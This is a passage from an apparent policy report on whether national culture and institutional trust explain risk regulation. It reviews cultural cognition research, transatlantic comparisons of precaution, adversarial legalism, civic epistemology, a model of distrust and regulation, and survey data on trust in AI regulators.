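Cultural differences seem to last for decades, at least in rough outline. Culture is therefore more likely to explain lasting differences between countries than to explain policy reversals, because a culture that barely changes cannot by itself explain why a government drops a policy after ten years.

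### Do individualists discount risk?

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues turned Douglas and Wildavsky's scheme into survey questions. Their Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2011) describes two scales, one running from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism. This gave "individualist" another meaning, because in Kahan's version a person can be both individualist and hierarchical, a combination that falls in the corner Douglas and Wildavsky called fatalism.

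Kahan's group expects people to form beliefs about risk that suit their values, a tendency they call *cultural cognition*. People who admire commerce will be uncomfortable believing that it is dangerous, because that belief would justify restricting it, while people who blame commerce for inequality will welcome the same belief.

They tested this on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. It was a good subject because few people had informed opinions about it. Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, describe a survey of about 1,850 Americans in December 2006. Of the 1,500 who received no information, 81% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 89% had a view on whether its benefits outweighed its risks. The other 350 first read two short paragraphs, one on possible benefits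 and one on possible risks. Everyone then rated the benefits relative to the risks on a four-point scale, with higher scores more favorable.

| Average rating | No information | Balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

Without information, individualists were slightly less favorable than communitarians, by 0.08 points, but with it they were more favorable by 0.19 points. This 0.27-point shift was in the direction the theory predicts, although the average for the whole sample barely changed. The shift was statistically significant at the 5% level in a one-tailed test, which is more lenient than the usual two-tailed test.

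The experiment supports the idea that people with different values draw different conclusions from the same facts. But the effect is modest, and the experiment compared two sets of people, so nobody observed an individual change their mind. Values also explained little of people's initial reactions. The strongest predictor of how they judged the risks was whether nanotechnology made them feel good or bad, which explained about 11% of the variation in their judgments after accounting for other factors. Individualism explained less than half a percent of the variation in those feelings.

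Two further experiments complicate the theory. In the first, about 1,600 Americans read two arguments about nanotechnology, one for developing it now and regulating it later, the other for regulating it first. When the arguments came from fictional experts, people tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their values, whichever position that expert took. When experts with different values appeared on both sides, people's views moved closer together.

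In the other experiment, the researchers varied which use of nanotechnology they emphasized. When they emphasized consumer goods, individualists saw greater benefits and communitarians and egalitarians saw greater risks. When they emphasized monitoring pollution, which helps government regulate industry, the pattern reversed. How individualists judge a technology therefore depends on what it is for and who vouches for it, and they do not discount technological risk in general. A technology's uses and the people who vouch for it can change while the culture stays the same.

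### Do individualists want less government?

Pitlik and Rode examined attitudes to government directly, using surveys from 1990 to 2013 that covered up to 309,557 people in 99 countries. They measured support for government intervention on a scale that combined three questions: whether government should take more responsibility for providing for people, whether it should own more businesses, and whether competition is harmful. They compared people within the same country and year, and controlled for income, education, religion and other characteristics.

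Self-directed people scored only 0.05 standard deviations lower on support for intervention, less than half the gap between women and men. People who believed in self-determination scored 0.33 standard deviations lower, a larger gap than the one between the political left and center.

Most of this larger effect came from the belief that hard work brings success (−0.39), and the rest from a feeling of control over one's life (−0.11). The figure for hard work may be too high, because one of the three questions about intervention asked whether competition is good because it "stimulates people to work hard". People who believe in hard work are likely to agree with this statement whatever they think of government.

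Trust also changed the effect of self-direction. Let *D* be a person's confidence in the state minus their confidence in major companies, so that *D* runs from −1 to 1. Pitlik and Rode's estimates give

effect of self-direction = −0.050 + 0.105 × *D*

Among people who trust companies much more than the state (*D* = −0.5), being self-directed goes with about 0.10 standard deviations less support for intervention. Among people who trust the state much more (*D* = 0.5), the effect is almost exactly zero. People who value independence object to a government they trust less than business, rather than to government as such. The effect of self-determination, by contrast, hardly depended on trust, so this kind of individualism seems to have an influence of its own.

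None of the three questions mentioned safety, though. A person can oppose state ownership of drug companies and still want the state to test the drugs those companies make.

### Does policy follow?

Economists have linked culture to actual rules by counting the steps a government requires to open a business. Davis and Williamson (2016), in *Culture and the regulation of entry*, found that more individualist countries regulate new firms more lightly. The relationship was stronger in democracies and in common law countries, where judges develop much of the law through their rulings. This fits the idea that culture shapes what people want and institutions determine how far they get it.

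Their 2018 paper covers the rules for foreign firms in 65 countries, using World Bank data from 2011 and 2012 and the updated individualism index. A country one standard deviation more individualist, roughly the gap between Cyprus and Australia, required 17% fewer procedures and 44% fewer days. Those percentages are approximations from a logarithmic model, and the exact reductions are nearer 16% and 36%. On an index that combines procedures and days, the difference was 0.41 standard deviations. Adding measures of democracy changed the results little.

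Adding national income to the model shrank the estimated effect of individualism by about a third, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. Davis and Williamson answer that individualism helps make countries rich, so controlling for income removes part of the effect they want to measure. They may be right, but rich countries may also have simpler paperwork for other reasons, and 65 countries observed once are too few to settle the question.

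The measure is also somewhat circular. One of the four questions behind the updated index asks whether private or government ownership of business should increase, so a country scores as more individualist partly because its people want less government in business. When Davis and Williamson controlled for attitudes to state ownership and for left-right ideology, the relationship remained significant, but only at the 10% level.

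A more basic problem is that the number of forms a founder must fill in to register a company is a poor guide to how a country treats uncertain risks, such as the introduction of a dangerous product. New Zealand is one of the lightest regulators of foreign firms in the data, yet its laws have barred nuclear-powered ships from its waters since 1987.

Evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic is closer to the subject of this report. In *Rugged Individualism and Collective Inaction during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Bazzi and colleagues found less social distancing in American counties with a longer frontier history, and weaker efforts by local governments to control the virus. All the counties had the same federal government and faced the same disease, which rules out many other explanations. But pandemic measures ask all residents to change how they live, whereas regulating a laboratory or an AI company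 restricts a few organizations. Individualists may find such regulation much easier to accept.

The closest cross-national evidence for AI concerns government readiness rather than regulation. *The association between national culture and AI readiness* (Komatsu, Ždanovič and colleagues, 2026) compared Hofstede's scores for 61 countries with the 2024 Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights. Individualism and readiness correlated at 0.55. In a model with all six of Hofstede's cultural dimensions, a country one standard deviation more individualist (about 24 points) scored 0.44 standard deviations higher on readiness.

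The index combines 40 indicators of how prepared a government is to use AI in public services, covering the government itself, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. A government with skilled officials and excellent data would be about as ready whether it licensed every AI model or none. Some rules, such as data protection laws, raise a government's score, so a high score may partly reflect more regulation.

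The model also leaves out income. Rich countries tend to be individualist and can afford data centers and technical staff, so wealth could explain much of the correlation. If governments that are ready to use AI are also better able to regulate it, individualist countries also tend to have more regulatory capacity. Their culture might make them less willing to regulate while their capacity makes them more able to. Measuring only one of these factors could therefore lead to wrong conclusions about both.

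### The case for trial and error

Much of this research treats individualists as people who misjudge risk. Wildavsky, Douglas's co-author on *Risk and Culture*, later argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies discover and correct more dangers through trial and error than by prohibiting things in advance. People can oppose early restrictions for this reason without thinking the risks are small.

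Wildavsky argued that nobody can foresee most of the harms or most of the benefits of a new technology, and that the same product often brings both. A vaccine, for example, may injure a few people and protect millions. In his view, regulators who demand proof of safety before any trial prevent the experience that would reveal a product's dangers, and they prolong the older dangers that the product would have reduced. He preferred *resilience*, the ability to cope with harms as they appear, to *anticipation*, the attempt to prevent them all beforehand. Wealth and knowledge make a society more resilient, and he thought that both grow faster when people are free to experiment.

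As an invented example, suppose that companies propose 100 new products and nobody can tell which are dangerous. Ten of them will each kill 20 people before their makers withdraw them, and 30 will each save 20 lives a year. If the government permits everything, the products kill 200 people and save 600 in the first year, a net gain of 400 lives. If it forbids everything, it prevents the 200 deaths but loses the chance to save the 600, and at the end of the year it still does not know which ten products were dangerous.

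Thalidomide supports both sides of the argument. Frances Kelsey's caution spared many American families, but doctors discovered the danger because Europeans had used the drug. The United States benefited from evidence that came from terrible harm to people in other countries.

The usual reply is that trial and error works only when people can survive the error and correct it. In the example, each dangerous product killed 20 people and then left the market. Suppose there is some chance that one of the 100 products would kill a million people before anyone could stop it. If no such product exists, permitting everything saves 400 lives in the first year, so the expected loss outweighs the gain once the chance exceeds 400 in a million, or one in 2,500. For a new kind of technology, nobody may be able to tell whether the chance is above that figure.

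The biologists who postponed their gene-splicing experiments in 1974 were worried about irreversible harm, since nobody can recall a bacterium that has escaped and multiplied. Other harms are reversible in principle but, as Collingridge warned, hard to reverse once an industry has grown up around their source.

Wildavsky accepted prevention where people can predict a danger and know how to avert it, but he objected to prevention based on guesses. He could add that delay also does irreversible harm, since a patient who dies waiting for a treatment gains nothing from its later approval. But a delay usually deprives people only of the benefits they would have had while waiting, whereas a large enough disaster could leave nobody able to learn from the mistake. Waiting also has to produce something useful, because if a year's ban brings no better way to identify the lethal product, the government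 faces the same choice when the ban ends.

Contained experiments partly answer both objections, because they let people learn from errors while limiting how far harm spreads. But they would not reveal problems like smog, which appear only with mass use.

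## Do national cultures explain regulation? The United States and Europe since 1960

The contrast between Wildavsky's trial and error and demanding proof of safety first fits an old stereotype of risk-taking Americans and cautious Europeans. Commentators often treat the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, as new proof of that stereotype.

Comparing the United States and Europe is a good way to test whether culture determines regulation. Both are rich and democratic, with fairly capable regulators, and since 1960 they have faced mostly the same products at about the same time. But their cultures differ less than the stereotype suggests, because several European countries also score high on individualism.

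### Are Americans less cautious?

Weber and Ancker (2010), in *Risk Perceptions and Risk Attitudes in the United States and Europe*, reviewed experiments that compared people in different countries. They distinguished how large a risk seems to someone from how willing that person is to accept a risk of that size. In one study, people in China, the United States, Germany and Poland said how much they would pay for risky investments. The Chinese offered the most and the Americans the least, with the Germans closer to the Chinese than to the Americans. The Americans thought the risks were largest, and differences in perceived risk explained all of the difference in price.

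The researchers suspected that people in a collectivist society can count on relatives to help if they lose money, whereas Americans expect to bear the loss alone. To test this, they gave Chinese and American participants three choices: savings or stocks, a safe or a provocative topic for a term paper, and a painkiller with a predictable or an unpredictable effect. The Chinese participants took more risk than the Americans with money, but not with grades or health, which relatives cannot replace.

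If this explanation is right, individualism makes people more cautious about money, the reverse of the stereotype. None of these experiments concerned regulation, and Weber and Ancker leave to further research whether such differences help explain American and European policy. But because people's caution varies with the kind of risk, a general national attitude to risk is unlikely to explain those policies.

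### Vogel's reversal

In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), Vogel argued that American rules were usually stricter than European ones between 1960 and 1990, for example on pesticides, new drugs, car emissions and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He found that this reversed after about 1990, when Europe usually had the stricter rules on issues such as hormones in beef, genetically modified crops, antibiotics in animal feed and hazardous materials in electronics.

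In *The Politics of Precaution*, a short summary of his book in The Regulatory Review, Vogel gives three causes. One is public opinion. After 1990, Europeans raised louder and more frequent alarms about unacceptable risks, while Americans became fairly content with existing rules.

Political leaders' preferences also changed. Some of the largest expansions of American environmental regulation came under the Republican presidents Richard Nixon and George H. W. Bush, but from the mid-1990s Republicans in Congress strongly opposed such regulation. Meanwhile, European leaders, including influential politicians on the right, tied the growth of the EU's single market to stricter standards.

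The remaining cause is that new rules had to pass different tests in the United States and Europe. American officials increasingly had to justify rules with formal risk assessments, which guard against restricting a harmless product. After several failures that many people blamed on weak rules, Europeans adopted the precautionary principle, which is meant to keep harmful products off the market.

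All three causes can change within a decade, so they avoid the main problem with explanations based on fixed cultures. But in a review for the London School of Economics, Beinisch finds the account convincing for food, where mad cow disease made Europeans distrust their regulators, and less so elsewhere. California adopted stricter rules than Europe on vehicle and greenhouse gas emissions while the federal government held back. Germany raised standards across the EU, but California had less influence over the rest of the United States. National opinion and national leaders do not explain either fact very well.

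The timing of the third cause also looks wrong. Wiener and colleagues point out that Presidents Carter and Reagan required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules at least a decade before Vogel's turning point, and that the EU adopted a similar requirement from 2001. If such analysis restrains precaution, it should have restrained the Americans before 1990 and the Europeans after 2001. This is a strong objection to the claim that a new requirement caused the shift, but a weaker one to the claim that American officials and courts began to apply an old requirement more strictly.

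### What happened to 100 risks

The random sample of 100 risks offers a test of Vogel's pattern. Hammitt and colleagues sorted the risks by how the relative strictness of American and European rules changed between 1970 and 2004:

| Pattern | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Moved toward greater European strictness | 21 |
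| Moved toward greater American strictness | 14 |
| Went back and forth, or had another complex pattern | 12 |

Only five of the 21 risks that moved toward Europe show the full reversal Vogel describes, from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. One risk reversed in the opposite direction. The figure of 33 for equal strictness includes the 12 ties scored for lack of information. Without those ties, the figure is 21, still more than for any other single pattern.

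The overall shift was small. Suppose that a risk scores one point when it moves from "one side stricter" to "equal" or the other way round, and two points for a full reversal. Sixteen risks moved one step toward Europe and five moved two steps, which makes 26 points. Thirteen moved one step toward the United States and one moved two, which makes 15. The average shift is therefore

(26 − 15) / 100 = 0.11

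toward Europe, on a scale where a full reversal of every risk would score 2. The result would be much the same if five or six risks had reversed and the other 94 or 95 had not moved.

Even this may be an overestimate. The researchers worked in the United States and found old American rules more easily than old European ones, which would make American regulation look stricter in the 1970s than it was. When they gave less weight to uncertain judgments, the shift between the first and last five years fell from 0.12 to 0.06. The two people who scored the risks also differed by about 0.1 on average, as much as the shift, although both found a slight shift toward greater European strictness after 1990. Hammitt and colleagues call their results "weakly consistent" with Vogel's claim.

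The scores moved toward greater American strictness during the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan was president and few people thought the White House favored regulation. This fits Vogel's account badly, because one would expect the opposite if leaders' preferences mattered as much as he thinks.

The 20 constant differences are the best evidence on culture. If Americans had a lasting tolerance for risk that shaped their laws, Europe should have been stricter on most of them. Europe was stricter on 11 and the United States on nine. A fair coin tossed 20 times would give a split at least that uneven about 82% of the time.

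However, the sample was not designed to compare national cultures. For each risk, the researchers looked for the most precautionary country in Europe, and they used an American state's rules where these were earlier or stricter than the federal ones. Some scores may therefore compare California with Sweden. The United States and Europe could look equally strict this way even if most Americans lived under weaker rules than most Europeans.

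### Why the two accounts disagree

The two sides rarely disagree about individual cases. Both find that Europe has been stricter than the United States since 1990 on beef hormones, genetically modified food, chemicals and climate change, and that the two have converged on new drugs. Wiener and colleagues identify only one case that the two books judge differently, mad cow disease, where they count American restrictions on blood donors. Vogel left these out because he was studying risks caused by business.

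Vogel chose his cases differently from Wiener and colleagues, which matters because a list of prominent risks leaves out most of those that the United States and Europe treat alike. Several risks in Vogel's chapter on food and agriculture fit his pattern, but Wiener and colleagues found seven patterns in that category of their own data, including the reversal that Vogel describes.

Vogel replies that he was writing about important risks caused by business, not all risks. In a preliminary check, Wiener and colleagues judged that businesses caused at least 80 of their 100 risks, directly or indirectly. All five reversals were among the 80, so the share of reversals rises only from 5% to 6%.

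Importance is harder to dismiss. Wiener and colleagues think it highly implausible that a few reversed risks could outweigh all the rest, but risks differ enormously in how many people they harm. Suppose each of the five reversed risks mattered ten times as much as each of the other 95. Those five would then contribute 100 points instead of ten, and the average shift would be

(100 + 16 − 15) / (50 + 95) ≈ 0.70

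This would be a substantial change, about a third of a complete reversal. But Vogel has not shown that his cases deserve such weights, and the evidence on tobacco and fine-particle pollution points the other way. The sample counts against a general reversal, but it does not rule out one in the regulation that mattered most.

Some reviewers sided with Vogel anyway. According to Wiener and colleagues, Adam Burgess accepted that their evidence was better but thought Vogel had captured the character of European precaution, while Jane Winn preferred Vogel's story but admitted that her own view was impressionistic. Durodie (2013) complained in *Precautionary Tales* that neither book really explains how or why precaution arose. This is a fair criticism of Wiener and colleagues, who attribute the pattern to the particular crises, people and institutions involved in each risk. Their explanation may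 well be true, but it does little to help predict the next case.

A later review of food, cars, chemicals and medicines also found that the United States was stricter in some cases and Europe in others. IRGC's *Transatlantic patterns of risk regulation* (2017), which the European Parliament originally commissioned, reports that the United States was stricter on unpasteurized dairy products and car exhaust pollutants, and that it enforced its exhaust standards more vigorously. The review relies heavily on the same research as Wiener and colleagues, so it is not fully independent support.

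One of its examples shows that the word "stricter" can mislead, because the two sides take precautions against different dangers. American producers may wash chicken in chlorine to kill salmonella, while the EU restricts the chlorine and requires farmers and processors to control salmonella earlier.

Vogel and his critics still agree that fixed cultures of risk do not determine regulation. This was a change of mind for Vogel, who had argued in 1986 that countries have distinct styles of regulation.

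Culture might still influence aspects of regulation other than its strictness. Burgess argued that European precaution is often symbolic, a way for Europeans to express their identity. Wiener and colleagues accept this but insist that symbols are not policies. Two other scholars have looked for national differences in how governments make and justify rules.

### Courts and divided government

The political scientist Robert Kagan thinks that Americans regulate in an unusual way, regardless of how much protection their rules provide. He calls this approach *adversarial legalism*, which means making policy, carrying it out and settling disputes through lawsuits dominated by lawyers. Kritzer describes its two main features in *American Adversarialism* (2004). People readily invoke legal rights, procedures and penalties against one another, and the opposing parties, rather than judges or officials,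 gather the evidence and make the arguments.

When an agency in the United States limits a chemical, the manufacturer may sue because it thinks the limit is too strict, and an environmental group may sue because it thinks the limit is too lax. The agency therefore writes a long, detailed rule that it can defend in court. In western Europe, officials and companies traditionally worked out rules together in private, with little influence from courts, according to the political scientist R. Daniel Kelemen on the book website Rorotoko.

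Kagan traces the American style to a conflict between two popular attitudes. Americans expect government to protect them from serious harm, and he thinks these demands rose sharply from about 1960. But they also distrust concentrated power, so they have kept authority divided among Congress, the president, the courts and the states. Congress is reluctant to build large agencies and instead lets people enforce policy by suing. The Regulatory Review's *Kagan the Explorer* (2013) describes the appeal of this as "government on the cheap". In effect, private lawyers supply some of the capacity that a regulator would otherwise need to discover and punish violations.

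In Kagan's account, Americans want a great deal of protection but do not trust officials to provide it. This differs from plain individualism, which would lead people to want less protection.

The main evidence comes from *Regulatory Encounters*, a collection of ten case studies that Kagan edited with the lawyer Lee Axelrad in 2000. Each follows one multinational company that operated under similar kinds of regulation in the United States and at least one other place, such as Japan, Britain, Germany or the Netherlands. The subjects include industrial waste, contaminated factory sites and patents. Because the company is the same, differences in its experience are more likely to come from the countries. Kagan and Axelrad found that the American system imposed higher costs and longer delays, often without protecting the public better. They also warned that ten cases were too few to support unqualified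 generalizations about any country's legal system.

This theory is largely compatible with the results for the 100 risks, which measured rules on paper. If American penalties are harsher, the same rule may restrain a company more in the United States than in Europe. Fear of lawsuits may also make companies careful where no rule exists, which a count of rules would miss.

Kritzer finds Kagan's account of the causes of adversarial legalism unsatisfying. Canada and Germany also divide power between national and regional governments, and in 2002 surveys, fewer than four in ten people in several European countries trusted their government. Yet none of these countries developed the American style. Perhaps it takes both divided power and distrust, or perhaps Americans have more faith in law. Kritzer also doubts that adversarial legalism grew as much as Kagan believes. The median federal trial lasted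 one day in 1960 and two in 2000, and the number of lawsuits has risen and fallen throughout American history.

Europe has since provided something close to an experiment, because the EU divided authority among more institutions and opened national markets while Europeans' legal traditions changed more slowly. Kagan expected those traditions, and the national institutions behind them, to keep adversarial legalism out. Kelemen argues in *Kagan the Comparativist* (The Regulatory Review, 2013) that a milder version, which he calls "Eurolegalism", is spreading anyway. EU policymakers have come to rely more on lawsuits to enforce their rules because a fragmented government has few other means.

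If Kelemen is right, institutions can change a country's style of regulation within a few decades. But he accepts that older legal cultures still limit the change, and Europe has not simply adopted American-style litigation. Institutions and legal culture both seem to shape regulation. Kelemen developed his theory from these same European changes, so they are weaker evidence for it than a fresh case would be.

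### How the public expects claims to be proved

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and society at Harvard, looks at a different part of political culture, which she calls *civic epistemology*. *Civic Epistemologies* describes this as the way a country's public expects the state to produce, test and use expert knowledge. Jasanoff introduced the term in *Designs on Nature* (2005), which compares how the United States, Britain and Germany handled biotechnology, including embryo research and genetically modified crops.

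In her account, Americans expect rival experts to argue in the open and to support their claims with formal, preferably numerical, evidence. The British put more weight on the judgment of experienced people with a record of public service. Germans expect a committee representing the relevant institutions and points of view to reason its way to an agreed position. The same scientific finding could therefore settle a question in one country and leave it open in another. Jasanoff (2022), in *The Discontents of Truth & Trust in 21st Century America*, adds that experts must follow their society's accepted methods to gain broad acceptance.

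This could explain some differences that individualism cannot. A British minister may satisfy the public by relying on a respected scientist's word, while an American official who does the same may face demands for the data, even if neither public is more afraid of the technology. The theory also allows for sudden change, because a public that relies on trusted experts may lose confidence in a whole system when those experts turn out to be wrong.

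Its flexibility is also a weakness. In *Constructive Critique*, Sudall (2022) makes two objections. The more serious is that scholars in Jasanoff's field do not properly test such claims against real-world evidence. If a researcher infers a country's civic epistemology from a dispute over biotechnology and then uses it to explain the same dispute, the dispute cannot show that the explanation is wrong. Sudall also asks why anyone should compare cultures if what works in one does not carry over to another. This objection is weak, since a comparison can be useful even when no country can copy another.

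A fairer test would be to describe the country's expectations from one field, such as medicines, and use them to predict how people will argue about another, such as nuclear waste. The person making the prediction should not know the outcome.

### Telling the explanations apart

Individualism, adversarial legalism and civic epistemology could all contribute to the same decision, but they suggest different things to look for:

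| Explanation | What should differ between countries | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain individualism | How strict most rules are | Differences that run in both directions |
| Adversarial legalism | How often people sue, and how costly and punitive regulation is | Little litigation in other countries with divided power and public distrust |
| Civic epistemology | What kind of proof the public accepts | The same proof persuading people equally well everywhere |

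The evidence on the 100 risks fits poorly with a simple explanation based on individualism, though comparing the strictest jurisdictions leaves some doubt. Researchers could remove much of that doubt by scoring each European country separately. If the more individualist countries had weaker rules on a random set of risks, after allowing for income and regulatory capacity, individualism would look like a much stronger explanation than it does in the transatlantic comparison.

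New rights to sue are the most useful events for studying adversarial legalism. Suppose the EU lets citizens sue companies over a type of product that only officials could act on before. If lawsuits soon become common in every member country, institutions matter most. If they become common in only some, and suing costs about the same everywhere, older legal cultures are probably responsible for the difference.

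An experiment could test Jasanoff's account of civic epistemology. Researchers could present one safety finding about an unfamiliar technology in three ways: as a numerical risk assessment that rival experts have attacked and defended, as the judgment of a respected public scientist, and as the agreed view of a representative committee. They would then assign the versions at random to people in the United States, Britain and Germany. If Jasanoff is right, the most persuasive version should differ by country in the way she describes. If individualism explains the responses instead, individualists in all three countries should resist any version that supports restrictions.

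Even a clear result would not fully separate Kagan's explanation from Jasanoff's. Americans may prefer open argument between rival experts because they have watched courts settle disputes that way for generations, or they may have given courts so much power because they already preferred it. A survey taken today cannot show whether the preference or the courts' power came first.

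## Institutional trust: why both trust and distrust can produce oversight

In Jasanoff's account of Britain, people accept a finding because they trust the expert who vouches for it. Trust might therefore explain decisions that individualism does not, but scholars disagree about its effect. Some think a government can oversee a technology only if the public trusts it. Others think governments regulate because people do not trust one another. Both may be right, because they often mean trust in different people.

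### Four kinds of trust

Social trust concerns people in general. Two forms of institutional trust also matter here: trust in regulators and trust in developers, the companies and scientists who make a technology. Trust in the technology itself is a willingness to rely on it, for example by following a chatbot's medical advice. This kind of trust covers several attitudes. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) argues that trust in AI varies with the system, the person and the situation.

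People can combine these attitudes in any way. An airline passenger may trust the aircraft and the authority that certified it, yet suspect that the manufacturer would cut corners if it could.

Trust of any kind can also be higher or lower than an institution deserves, as two hypothetical food safety agencies show. One is honest and thorough, and 95 of every 100 products it approves are safe, but hardly anyone believes it because its predecessor covered up a scandal. The other is captured by the food industry and approves whatever companies submit. Only 60 of every 100 products it approves are safe, but the public doesn't know about the injuries and everyone believes the agency.

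Survey respondents would rate the captured agency higher than the honest one. Distrust of the honest agency would lead shoppers to avoid safe products it had approved, and politicians might ban some of them to calm the public. In the other country, nobody would demand changes because people trust the captured agency, so its oversight regime could last for years without restraining anyone.

### Two opposed arguments

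One argument holds that trust makes oversight possible because most people have to leave technical judgments to somebody else. They will willingly leave them to a regulator only if they think it is competent and honest. If they trust it, they will accept its approvals as well as its refusals, and the government can license a technology instead of banning it or leaving it unregulated. *Artificial intelligence technology, public trust, and effective governance* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI and treats public trust as necessary for governing any emerging technology.

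The opposing argument is that distrust of companies should lead to more regulation if politicians respond to public demand. People who expect companies to hide dangers want the government to stop them, while people who think companies are careful see little need for rules.

The arguments conflict only if "trust" means the same thing in both. The delegation argument is about regulators and the suspicion argument is about developers, so together they suggest four outcomes:

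| | People trust the regulator | People distrust the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust developers** | Light oversight that attracts little attention | Self-regulation |
| **People distrust developers** | Licensing and inspection | Bans, or rigid rules that leave officials no discretion |

These are expectations, not findings, and interest groups or a lack of regulatory capacity could prevent any of these outcomes. But the table shows why a survey question about trust in general cannot predict much about oversight.

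### A model of distrust and regulation

*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010), the best-known formal version of the suspicion argument, also explains why people might want more regulation from officials they consider corrupt. It models a society in which families teach children to be either civic or uncivic. Each person may then start a business that produces goods worth *y*, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. People who do not start a business produce nothing extra.

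Each uncivic entrepreneur imposes a harm *e* on society, perhaps through pollution or dangerous products, while civic entrepreneurs impose none. The economists assume that *e* is greater than 1, so an uncivic business always does more harm than good. They also give civic entrepreneurs a tiny productivity advantage, only to break ties.

Let α be the share of people who are civic. If anyone may start a business, everyone does. The average business produces 1/2, and a share 1 − α of them cause harm, so the net value to society is

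A = 1/2 − (1 − α) × *e*

People can instead vote to make entrepreneurs seek permission from officials. The officials come from the same population, so a share α of them are civic. Officials cannot tell which applicants are civic. A civic official fears the harm and refuses everybody, while an uncivic official admits anyone who pays a bribe. Applicants will pay a bribe of size *b* only if their *y* exceeds *b*, which is true of a share 1 − *b*. The official's income therefore depends on *b* × (1 − *b*), which is greatest when *b* is 1/2.

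Civic entrepreneurs refuse to pay. A business therefore opens only when an uncivic entrepreneur whose *y* is above 1/2 meets an uncivic official. Such businesses produce 3/4 on average, and bribes merely move money from one person to another, so the net value under regulation is

R = (1 − α)² × 1/2 × (3/4 − *e*)

Suppose that *e* is 2, and write *x* for the uncivic share, 1 − α. Then A = 1/2 − 2*x* and R = −5*x*²/8. Voters are indifferent when the two are equal:

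5*x*² − 16*x* + 4 = 0

The solutions are about 0.27 and 2.93, and a share cannot exceed 1, so *x* is 0.27. People therefore vote for free entry if more than about 73% of them are civic, and for regulation if fewer are.

| Share who are civic | Value with free entry | Value with corruptible officials |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| 60% | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| 0% | −1.50 | −0.63 |

In the bottom row everyone is uncivic, including the officials, but regulation still does less damage than free entry because the bribe keeps out the least productive half of the harmful businesses. Stopping all business would raise the value to zero, so people in this society, who think government is bad but business is worse, want even more control than they have.

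The vote also affects what families teach. With free entry, civic people do slightly better because of their small productivity advantage, so everyone eventually becomes civic. With regulation, an uncivic person can expect to gain 1/8 × (1 − α) from running a business and 1/4 × (1 − α) from taking bribes, while a civic person gains neither, so everyone eventually becomes uncivic. Distrust therefore leads to regulation that makes people less trustworthy. The society ends up in one of two stable equilibria, either complete honesty with no regulation or complete dishonesty with heavy regulation and corruption.

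The second half of this loop depends on the assumption that regulation rewards only dishonest people. A country that recruits honest officials and punishes bribery could regulate heavily without encouraging people to cheat.

### What the data show

Aghion and colleagues tested the model on up to 57 countries. They measured distrust as the share of World Values Survey respondents who said that one cannot be too careful in dealing with others, averaged over surveys from 1981 to 2003. Distrust alone accounted for 32% of the variation in the number of steps needed to open a business (on a logarithmic scale) and 11% of the variation in how rigid employment rules were.

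After controlling for income, education and population, the economists found that countries with ten more distrustful people in every hundred required about 15% more steps to open a business, on average. The equivalent estimate for employment rules was significant only at the 10% level. Finland, Norway and Sweden were exceptions, with high trust but rigid employment rules.

The other measures of distrust are more revealing. Countries where more people had no confidence at all in civil servants also required more steps to open a business. This is the model's oddest prediction, and the delegation argument gives no reason to expect it. Within countries, too, people who distrusted others were more likely to say that competition is harmful and that government should take more responsibility for providing for people, a result that differences between countries cannot explain.

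Among poor countries, distrust and regulation were not correlated. Aghion and colleagues point to formerly communist countries, which had low trust but had recently removed many controls, and argue that they had not yet reached an equilibrium. The model implies that such countries should see more corruption, less trust and growing demand for government control, and they report survey evidence of all three. The theory is still hard to refute, because it treats exceptions as countries that have not yet reached equilibrium.

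The correlations also do not establish what causes what. The economists considered using countries' legal traditions to isolate the effect of regulation, but decided against it because colonists brought their beliefs along with their laws.

Individualism is a rival explanation, since Davis and Williamson linked it to the same kind of business-entry rules. The English-speaking and Nordic countries, which have high trust and require few steps to start a business, also tend to be individualist. The main estimates in *Regulation and Distrust* do not control for individualism, so part of the estimated effect of trust may be due to individualism. The two may also interact, since Pitlik and Rode found that self-directed people's objections to government depended on how much they trusted it relative to business.

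### From business permits to dangerous technologies

A license to operate a reactor is very different from a permit to open a bakery, and several of the model's assumptions fit technological risk poorly.

The model assumes that officials cannot tell good applicants from bad ones, but a regulator with enough capacity can examine products and refuse only the dangerous ones. If honest officials in the model could identify and exclude every uncivic entrepreneur, the value to society would be α/2, which is 0.45 when 90% of people are civic. Free entry yields only 0.30, so even this trusting society would choose to regulate if the regulator cost less than the difference. Trust in a capable regulator can therefore produce oversight even where distrust of producers is low. The model leaves out this possibility because its officials are no better than anyone else.

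The size of the harm, *e*, also matters. If *e* is 10 instead of 2, people vote for free entry only when about 95% of them are civic, and if *e* is 100, the threshold is 99.5%. Differences in trust between countries should therefore matter most for moderately harmful products. If voters agreed that a few reckless people could do enormous damage with a technology, almost every society would want to control it. The model assumes that everyone knows *e*, but voters often disagree about how dangerous a new technology is.

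The model also attributes harm to uncivic people. But the biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 were worried about accidents that careful scientists might cause. Even a scientist who is rightly trusted to be honest can cause harm through ignorance.

In the model, entrepreneurs and voters belong to the same society. But American and Chinese companies build most frontier AI systems, so trusting other Danes gives a Dane little reason to trust the developers. A country that imports its AI could therefore have both high social trust and strong demand for AI regulation.

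### Whom people trust to regulate AI

The broadest survey of trust in AI regulators comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, report interviews with 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and with 3,605 Americans in March. Pew asked whether people trusted each of four authorities to regulate AI effectively. The figures are medians across the 25 countries:

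| | Trust | Do not trust |
|---|---|---|
| Their own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Trust in one's own country ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India, where 71% had a lot of trust. Americans were almost evenly split, with 44% trusting their country and 47% not.

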